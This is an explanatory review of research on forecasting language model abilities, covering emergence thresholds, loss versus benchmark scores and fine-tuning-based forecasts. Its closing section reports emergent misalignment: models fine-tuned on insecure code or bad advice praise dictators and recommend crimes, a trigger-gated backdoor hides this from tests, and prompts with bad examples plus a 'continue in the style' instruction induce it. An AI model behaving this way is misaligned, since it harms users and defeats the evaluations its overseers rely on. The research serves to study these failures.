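The jumps remained under continuous measures, which is evidence against the mirage argument. One such measure was the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all four options. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The Brier score improved before the threshold but was no better than 0.75, so Du and colleagues don't count this as progress on the task.

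The value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer used to measure it, so it can't be compared with losses measured on other text, such as GPT-3.5's 0.99 on OpenAI's code. More fundamentally, a test score depends on the model's loss on particular answers, which doesn't have to fall when its average loss over the training text does.

### Same data, same curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what determines the relationship between the two losses. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared models that differed in their data, tokenizer, architecture, size or training settings. In nearly every case, the loss on correct test answers followed a curve of the form

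test loss ≈ K × (pretraining loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention, hardly moved it.

This strongly supports Du and colleagues' claim as long as the data stay the same. But we can't tell from a smooth curve for test loss when a model will start answering correctly. Mamba followed the curve even on a science test where it never scored above chance.

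The threshold can also vary between abilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models to recall number sequences from their prompts. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but models of different sizes generally learned it at about the same loss, around 0.065 for one part of the task and just over 0.1 for another.

### Llama 2 with and without English

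*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 2 trained further on different data. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from Meta whose original training text was less than 0.005% Basque. The researchers continued its pretraining for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, using only Basque for one version and a mixture that was 20% English for the other. They then tested both in Basque on trivia, language proficiency, reading and public exams, mostly with five worked examples in the prompt.

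The 7-billion-parameter versions had very similar loss curves on Basque text. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the test score of the version with English suddenly rose by 8 points. The other version never made this jump and finished at 28.9%, when guessing would give 25.6%. The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and languages:

| Starting model and new language | Loss with English | Loss without English | Test score with English | Test score without English |
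|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 1.21 | 1.28 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 1.04 | 1.03 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 0.55 | 0.60 | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 0.42 | 0.39 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 0.74 | 0.75 | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 1.18 | 1.12 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

The first row alone leaves some doubt, because the version with English also had a slightly lower loss. But in three of the other rows, the version without English had the lower loss and still did worse on the tests. The difference was small for Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque fairly well before the extra training.

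### Testing in-context learning without language

A multiple-choice test in Basque requires knowledge of Basque, but it also requires the model to work out from the examples what kind of answer to give. To measure the second skill separately, Elhady and colleagues built Copain, short for "contextual pattern inference". A prompt might look like this:

> 31, 12, 58: 58
> 40, 9, 22: 40
> 17, 65, 33:

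The answer is 65, because the rule is to pick the largest number. The prompt doesn't state this rule. The seven tasks are to find the largest, smallest or middle of three numbers, the only even number among odd ones, the only odd number among even ones, and the alphabetically first or last of three letters. Each task has 150 questions.

The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.7% on Copain. With English in the mixture, the score fell slightly over the first 2,000 steps and ended at 43.4%. Without English, it fell almost to zero in the first few steps and recovered only to 20.1%. Basque test scores did not diverge until around step 3,000, so the drop in the Copain score was a very early warning.

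Picking an item from each list at random would score about 31%, so a score near zero means the model had mostly stopped answering with items from the list. It may have lost the ability to follow the format of the examples, a more basic skill than working out a rule.

The researchers also measured the models' loss on the Basque test answers. When the training data included English, the wrong answers became less likely early in training while the right ones did not. Without English in the data, both became much less likely in the first few steps, and the model never learned to separate them as well as the model trained with English did. Measuring loss could therefore have revealed the problem, but only on text that looked like the test prompts.

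### Large early changes to the weights

Elhady and colleagues suspected that the sudden switch of language had pushed the weights too far, so they measured how far the weights had moved from their original values. After 100 steps, this distance was seven times as large without English as with it, and after 1,000 steps it was 15 times as large. The version without English changed more in its first ten steps than the other did in the whole run.

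If the damage happens that early, the model should not need English after the start of training. The researchers included English for the first 1,000 steps and then removed it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.1% on the Basque tests and 42.9% on Copain, about the same as with English throughout training.

The other remedy used no English at all. After each training step, the researchers averaged the new weights with the previous ones:

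weights = 0.92 × previous weights + 0.08 × new weights

With this averaging, the model scored 34.9% on the Basque tests and 42.7% on Copain, with a lower loss than either of the original versions. This is good evidence that limiting the change in the weights helps, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Taken literally, the formula shrinks every step to 8% of its size, much as a lower learning rate would. Yet when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth in early trials, the model learned Basque poorly and scored only 27.4% on the tests. They also had to adjust the averaging for each language, applying it every ten steps for Arabic.

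Preserving in-context learning was not enough for the model to do well on the Basque tests. The researchers also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of additional ones. The LoRA model kept most of its Copain score (39.6%), and its loss on Basque was 1.30, close to that of the other versions. But it scored only 28.0% on those tests. A forecaster who checked both loss and Copain would have expected a higher score.

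### Knowledge that is too rare to learn

The training mixture can also determine whether a model learns a body of knowledge at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into educational web pages. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A model with 70 million parameters recalled 0.8% of these facts when biographies made up 25% of the text, 7.3% at 30%, and 58.1% at 45%. These figures are averages over three seeds, whose results differed by only a few points. At 20%, training 16 times as long made almost no difference.

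They found a similar threshold in model size. With the mixture fixed, small models recalled almost none of the facts, but accuracy rose above 60% once models passed a certain size.

Gu and colleagues explain both thresholds by a network's limited capacity. Training reduces the total loss, so it should use capacity wherever that reduces the total most. Suppose one more unit of capacity would cut the loss on biographies by 10 or the loss on web text by 4. If biographies are 20% of the text, using the unit on biographies lowers the total by 0.2 × 10 = 2 and using it on web text lowers the total by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so web text is the better use. At 40%, the reductions are 4 and 2.4, so biographies are the better use. The facts are all equally common, so they all become worth storing at about the same point, which produces a jump.

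The break-even share in this example is 29%. A larger network has already captured the most useful patterns in web text, so an extra unit might reduce the loss there by only 2. The break-even share then falls to 17%. In general, the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where M is the model's capacity and α is the exponent in the scaling law for web text. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152. Doubling a model's size should therefore let it learn facts about 2.4 times as rare, and in the experiment the figure was about 2.2.

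The theory also suggested that discarding some of the biographies could help a model learn more of them. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of its training text. When the researchers kept only half of the biographies, each one appeared more often, and accuracy over the full set rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

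These thresholds are a problem for developers who test data mixtures on small models, because a source that is useless to a small model may be valuable to a large one, and developers can't tell this from the small model's scores. Real sources are less uniform than invented biographies, though. Wikipedia contains facts of very different frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect individual facts to have different thresholds, which would make the overall improvement more gradual.

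### When to rely on loss

Loss is a sound basis for comparing base models if they share their training data and tokenizer and their loss is measured on the same held-out text. The comparison may also hold when the training data differs in some ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of expanding a dataset and found that all the runs fell on one curve of test performance against loss.

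Predictions for a single task are much less reliable than predictions for an average across tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Training settings can also matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay and found some with similar losses but different downstream performance. In a few cases, the model with the lower loss did worse.

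Pachocki's proposal is harder to justify because rival developers train on different data. Measuring every model on the same text would make their losses comparable, but models with equal losses could still have different abilities. A limit based on loss could also change how developers train models. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

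Developers should measure in-context learning directly whenever they continue training on a new language or subject, or make a large change to the data mixture. The Basque results suggest testing within the first hundred steps, both with tasks that use arbitrary rules, like Copain's, and by measuring the loss on answers to realistic prompts. A fall in the Copain score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that training has failed. The Arabic model whose training data included English fell from 44.7% to 32.6% on Copain, yet its Arabic test score improved.

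## Forecasting tests on which current models still guess

A forecaster learns little from testing an ability directly if every model is guessing. Suppose five models of increasing size all score about 25% on a test with four options per question. Those scores are consistent with the next model reaching 60%, and also with no model ever improving. If they instead score 25%, 27%, 33%, 43% and 56%, a forecaster can estimate where the rise began and how steep it is, then extend the curve.

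In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call the first situation "pre-emergence" and the second "post-emergence". The best-known forecast of a model's abilities, the one for GPT-4, was post-emergence.

### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to smaller models:

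−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a × C^(−k)

The average is over problems, C is the computation used in training, and a and k are positive constants. Each of the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

In an invented example, a small model's average is 4, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 1.8%, and k is 0.2. Multiplying the computation by 1,000 divides the average by about 4, which lowers it to about 1 and raises the typical pass rate to about 37%.

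OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Forecasting across a factor of 1,000 in computation is impressive, but the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, which excluded problems that small models seem unable to solve. The same report includes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a gamble was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, scores fell as model size increased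 among the smaller models, but GPT-4 did very well.

Even after scores have started to rise, a formula that fits them well may still forecast poorly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted similar formulas to scores on school mathematics problems. Replacing computation with separate terms for model size and training tokens gave a closer fit overall, but the error was still comparatively large for the checkpoint that had used the most computation, which is at the end of the curve that matters for forecasting.

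### Counting very rare successes

Schaeffer and colleagues detected very rare successes by adding test questions. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues instead had the model answer each question many times. Their method, PassUntil, keeps generating answers until one or two are right or it reaches a limit of about 100,000, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. Two correct answers in 40,000 attempts would give a success rate of 0.005%.

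They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used all but the largest model in each series to predict the largest one's score. Their formula has the same shape as OpenAI's, with the number of parameters N in place of computation:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

They fitted it to each question separately, because a small model may already reliably solve the easy questions but rarely solve the hard ones. For the hardest questions, they also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

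The headline result, a HumanEval forecast of 5.987% against a real score of 5.990%, was the best of four forecasts. For the second series, the HumanEval forecast was 4.40% and the real score was 4.28%. The other two forecasts were too high in relative terms, by 1.7% for a test on dates and by 19% for a test on guessing films from emoji.

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time however often it tries. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For example, if the right option's probability rises from 30% to 35% as a model grows, but one wrong option's rises from 25% to 40%, the model starts getting the question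 wrong.

The curve may also change shape even when rare successes are detected. Hu and colleagues studied eight BIG-Bench tasks that test in-context learning with deliberately unusual input-output pairs. On five, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula, so extending the small models' trend would have given too low a forecast. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

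The researchers call this speeding up "accelerated emergence". They proved that a task with several reasoning steps should show the opposite pattern if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task. They suggest that a network may contain several circuits for the same task, and that a circuit that is worse in small models but improves faster as models grow will eventually overtake the others. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better, but they fitted it after seeing the results and did not look for the circuits inside the network.

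### Fine-tuning a weak model to see further ahead

Snell and colleagues got a signal from models that were still guessing on a task by fine-tuning them on examples of it. Scores began to rise in weaker models than they did without fine-tuning, and with more examples, the rise began in even weaker models.

They plotted scores against pretraining loss and described each curve as a flat line followed by a straight rise:

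score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the slope, and E is the emergence point. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, which means a weaker model. The shift follows

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast the emergence point for an ordinary few-shot prompt, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

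Suppose k is 0.01, α is 2 and C is 1.80. These values are invented, but they show how the method works:

| Examples | How the model gets them | Emergence point (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Fine-tuning | 2.38 |
| 500 | Fine-tuning | 2.19 |
| 125 | Fine-tuning | 2.03 |
| 5 | In the prompt | 1.83 |

If the best available model has a loss of 2.00, a forecaster can observe the three fine-tuned emergence points and use them to estimate the fourth. If scores rise from a guessing level of 25% by one percentage point for each 0.01 drop in loss past the emergence point, that model would score about 44% after fine-tuning on 500 examples and still score 25% with five examples in its prompt.

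The last step treats five examples in a prompt as if they were five fine-tuning examples, even though only fine-tuning changes the weights. The logarithm makes the forecast less sensitive to this assumption. In the invented case, using one or ten examples instead of five would move the forecast by less than 0.03. Snell and colleagues also found that the exact number made little difference on real tests.

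### How accurate the fine-tuning forecasts were

The researchers used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curves only to checkpoints of the smallest model, six to nine per test, and used the larger models to find the true emergence points. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

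| Test | Predicted emergence point (loss) | True emergence point (loss) | How far ahead, in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions came within 0.1 nats, the standard for success the researchers had chosen. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) To measure how far ahead the method could predict, they removed the later checkpoints and repeated the forecast. The last column compares the computation used for the earliest successful forecast with that used for the first model to pass the emergence point.

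These are good results for a problem that previously had no solution, but the method is fragile. Removing the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, the forecast narrowly failed without the last three checkpoints but succeeded without the last four. The figure of 3.9 times comes from that success. Someone making a real forecast couldn't know which of these fits to trust.

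The forecasts' 90% ranges were also too narrow. The true emergence point fell outside them on two of the four tests, MMLU and CoLA. If the ranges were accurate, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5% of the time.

A factor of four in computation is also a fairly short range for a forecast. It would not have covered the difference in computation between GPT-3's two largest models, if both trained on the same amount of text. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their range is far short of the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's easier forecast.

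The method was also tested on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of its problems. Fine-tuning again moved the emergence point, and the method predicted that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters for the ability to emerge, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has only 70 billion parameters.

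This case also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be generous. The predicted emergence point was only about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, but reaching it would take a model with more than four times as many parameters.

A more immediate use of the method is comparing training datasets. OpenLLaMA's second version was trained on different text from the first, and the method correctly predicted from the small models that the second version would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss. Because the training data differed, the researchers measured both versions' loss on the same separate text and fitted a curve to each.

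It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. On MMLU, adding five examples to the prompt didn't move it, and neither did training a prefix. Even the most restricted form of LoRA moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. So the weights probably have to change, but Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way or brings out an ability the model already has.

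### The order in which models learn tasks

Another approach is to predict which ability comes next. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models learn tasks in the same order. It used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that combine simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires changing the verb's form and putting it in capitals.

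The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where a model got 80% of the answers right. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The models learned copying first, simple string changes and finding facts in a passage fairly early, and arithmetic with several steps late.

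In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of the two tasks it combined. It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three.

The agreement between models depends on using the same accuracy threshold for all of them. When the researchers instead dated each task to the point where a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and at 80% it was 0.50. These dates often don't mean much, because a model whose accuracy never rises above 6% reaches half of its best score at 3%, when it has learned almost nothing.

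The fixed threshold also has a weakness. Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Two models that fail the same 20 tasks therefore get matching ranks on all 20, which can raise the correlation without giving any evidence about the order of learning.

The researchers also held out each composite task in turn and predicted its learning curve by combining the curves of the tasks with the most similar function vectors, the internal representations that also helped to identify the heads behind few-shot learning. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This R² is a squared correlation, so it measures whether a predicted curve has the right shape, not whether it is too high or too low throughout. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. It grew by another 13.5 points on average when the researchers used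 only simple tasks for comparison, so the learning curves of simple tasks were not enough to predict those of composite tasks well.

The method predicts a checkpoint's score on one task from its scores on the other tasks at that same checkpoint, so it doesn't predict scores at later checkpoints. The researchers also calculated each function vector from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task. The method can fill in a curve that nobody measured, but it can't predict when a model that is still guessing will stop.

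The order in which models learn tasks may be more useful. A developer who knows it could check whether a new model is learning tasks earlier or later than expected and prepare for the tasks that usually come next. But a task that no model has learned has no known place in the order.

### Using many public models

A single model family usually has only a few sizes, which makes it hard to locate where scores start to rise above guessing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got many more data points by combining about 100 public models from different families.

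Models trained with the same computation can differ greatly in ability, so the researchers didn't use computation as the common scale. They found that three numbers could summarise about 97% of the variation in base models' scores on standard benchmarks, and that the first number alone accounted for nearly 80%. It works as a measure of general ability. Within each family, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, but some families get more ability from the same computation than others. The forecast for a harder test is then an S-shaped curve:

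score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

S is the list of summary numbers, and the fitted constants β and α are the same for every family.

Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how stronger models would do on several tasks that researchers had called emergent. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Both results suggest that some apparent jumps come from plotting too few models. But as Snell and colleagues point out, both this approach and PassUntil assume that scores have already begun to improve, so adding more models that are all guessing would not help.

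In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used several thousand models to estimate how good a model can become after post-training, given the computation used to pretrain it. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which 98% of models should fall on or below, to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. Averaged over all six, the curve's error was 2.2 points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a fixed ceiling that ignored computation.

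The curve did worst on difficult competition mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising. In a related analysis, the estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so the early ceiling was not a limit on models of that size. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether a curve stays valid over time, not whether it extends to larger models, because they compared periods only over the range of computation that both periods covered.

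### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the next step when given the first half of a solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to measure progress before a model gets any answers right. They gave a model a solution written by an expert (in practice, a stronger language model) and recorded how highly the model ranked the expert's next token at each position. They measured and averaged these predictions in different ways to produce 80 "proxy metrics", some of which gave more weight to rare words or to places where the model was uncertain.

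They first ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. A combination of the metrics, fitted on other benchmarks, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. This is strong evidence that the metrics contain information about reasoning that general loss does not, although the researchers needed real scores on some benchmarks to choose the combination.

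They then used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model to forecast its accuracy on ten easier benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points using the proxy metrics, 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using computation. The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. On a set of easy science questions, the forecast using loss was off by 0.1 points and the one using the proxy metrics by 4.9.

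For the hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues predicted how the proxy metrics would change during pretraining, but not how accuracy would. A forecaster would still need to know how good the proxy has to be before correct answers appear. The training forecasts also come from one model family at one size. The method needs good solutions to learn from, and these may not exist for an ability that no person or model has.

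### How far small experiments can be trusted

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether curves fitted to small models extend to large ones, as much of this work assumes. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million.

The result depended mostly on how thoroughly the training settings, such as the learning rate, were tuned. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size was not enough to fit a reliable scaling law. Testing 64 gave a rough one, and 256 an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poorly tuned small models can therefore make a predictable trend look erratic.

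Even with good tuning, predictions become less reliable further from the data. The researchers fitted the same law several times, using a separate sample of 128 runs each time. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mainly because estimates of the lowest loss any model could reach varied widely. The laws worked across about a factor of ten in model size, but the researchers warn against choosing between models by extending such curves much further.

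This particularly affects the fine-tuning method, which predicts an emergence point as a loss. A developer then needs a scaling law to convert that loss into a model size or an amount of computation, and errors in the two steps add up. The developer also has to redo the conversion when the training data change, because models with the same loss may then have different abilities, as the Basque experiments showed. Lourie and colleagues recommend small experiments for improving a model's design on fixed data, where developers can identify the better design by its lower loss, without predicting particular abilities.

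### Predictions made before the result

OpenAI's coding forecast is the clearest case of a correct prediction made before the result. Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted curves in 2024 and promised to check them against future models. The APPS forecast came before any result too, but there will probably never be a Llama 2 model large enough to test it.

The other tests were retrospective. Hu and colleagues kept their largest models out of the fit, but published the forecasts and the real scores together. Liu and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues held back tasks, checkpoints or later models whose results already existed. Holding back data is a reasonable test, but researchers can still choose a method after seeing what works. Snell and colleagues, for example, compared several formulas for the shift in the emergence point on the same four benchmarks they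 used to show the method's accuracy.

None of these studies has predicted when models would stop guessing on a test and then confirmed the prediction. Berti and colleagues cite research that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not completely unpredictable, which seems about right. A convincing trial would use tests on which every current model still guesses, publish the range of computation at which models are predicted to stop guessing on each, and wait for larger models. It should include some tests that models are likely to keep failing. Larger OpenLLaMA models had already succeeded on all four of the fine-tuning study's main benchmarks, so nobody knows how often the method would predict an improvement that never comes.

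## Narrow examples that change a model's general behaviour

The forecasts so far concern abilities that somebody had thought to test. Training can also change how a model answers questions that have no obvious connection to the training data, and it's hard to forecast a change that nobody is looking for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered an example by accident. After they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means that the answers are malicious or encourage harmful acts, and "emergent" is used in its broad sense, because nobody trained the models to give such answers.

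### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight coding model from Alibaba on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did.

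The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Later studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense.

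Two controls helped narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant gave secure code in response to the same requests, and no misalignment appeared. In the other, the researchers kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. This also prevented the misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and the reason for writing it seemed to matter.

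The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests much more often than a "jailbroken" model, one whose safety training had been undone, so it had not simply become more obedient. The amount of data also mattered, since training on only 500 different examples caused little misalignment. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger. The resulting model behaved normally unless the trigger appeared, so a test without it would have missed the misalignment.

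Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found more misalignment from bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, than from insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer and no text to imitate. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively, on questions outside those subjects.

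Other results suggest that the effect is less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect tended to appear late in fine-tuning, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier.

Minor features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick correction, in which 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge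 or threshold.

### The same effect from a prompt

Afonin and colleagues showed that a few bad examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. They attributed this to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then investigated which part of the context matters.

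The prompts contained eight pieces of bad advice about either investing or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 general questions. The bad advice appeared either as example answers from an assistant or, in the same words, as documents to consult. With the example answers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 percentage points more often for investing and 32 points more often for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

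Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so the researchers also looked at 35 that didn't. On those, the rates for investing were 28.6% with example answers and 1.1% with documents, and the rates for sports were 31.4% and 1.4%. The advice had affected answers about philosophy and creative writing.

For investing, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, because Gemini refused more often. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several smaller open-weight models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

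Liu and colleagues then added an instruction to continue in the style of the preceding text. This raised the misalignment rate for the investment documents from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. So misalignment required both bad behaviour in the prompt and an instruction to continue in the same style.

When instructed to continue, Grok gave misaligned answers 35% of the time if the bad investment advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time if it appeared as output from a software tool. Gemini gave misaligned answers in both cases. Labelling the material as untrusted evidence in a system message, which has priority over the user's text, stopped the effect in Gemini. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get around that message.

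### Learning a fact that no document states

The insecure code examples included no statement that the assistant was malicious. If a model inferred this during training, it must have combined hints from many examples. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can infer ordinary facts this way. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is spread across the training data and is not in the prompt.

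In one task, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with meaningless names. One of these places, "City 50337", was really Paris. A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

The distance to Sydney alone puts the city on a circle with a radius of about 3,100 km, centred on the point in the mid-Atlantic opposite Sydney on the globe. The distance to New York gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which is right. The model must also know that Paris is at that point. To rule out easy clues, the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances.

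After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each place, the researchers asked it which city City 50337 was, which country it was in, and what people ate there. No training example had asked anything like this, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It consistently did better than the baseline, which was how often it gave the same answers when asked about the other places. We don't know whether it used anything like the method with circles.

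GPT-3.5 failed at this task when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling individual distances and combining them when asked. It doesn't show that training is generally better than in-context learning for such tasks, because the researchers had chosen tasks that suited fine-tuning and didn't let the model reason step by step about the examples in its prompt.

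Fine-tuned models could also state how biased a coin was after training only on individual flips, and could define some mathematical functions after training only on inputs and outputs. They never learned certain other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Deleting every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may therefore not be enough to keep a model from learning it.

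### A malicious character or a simpler rule

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model infers from its training examples who is writing, much as it can infer the source of a prompt. Pretraining text includes many kinds of authors and fictional characters, and the careless or malicious ones are more likely to give bad advice. Training on bad advice can therefore make such advice more probable by shifting the model towards one of these characters, or personas. The persona also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as dictators.

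The other explanation is that "give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers about code and good answers about everything else". Both rules fit the training data, and the model may learn the simpler one first. In a related explanation, which Nadaf calls accumulation, weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

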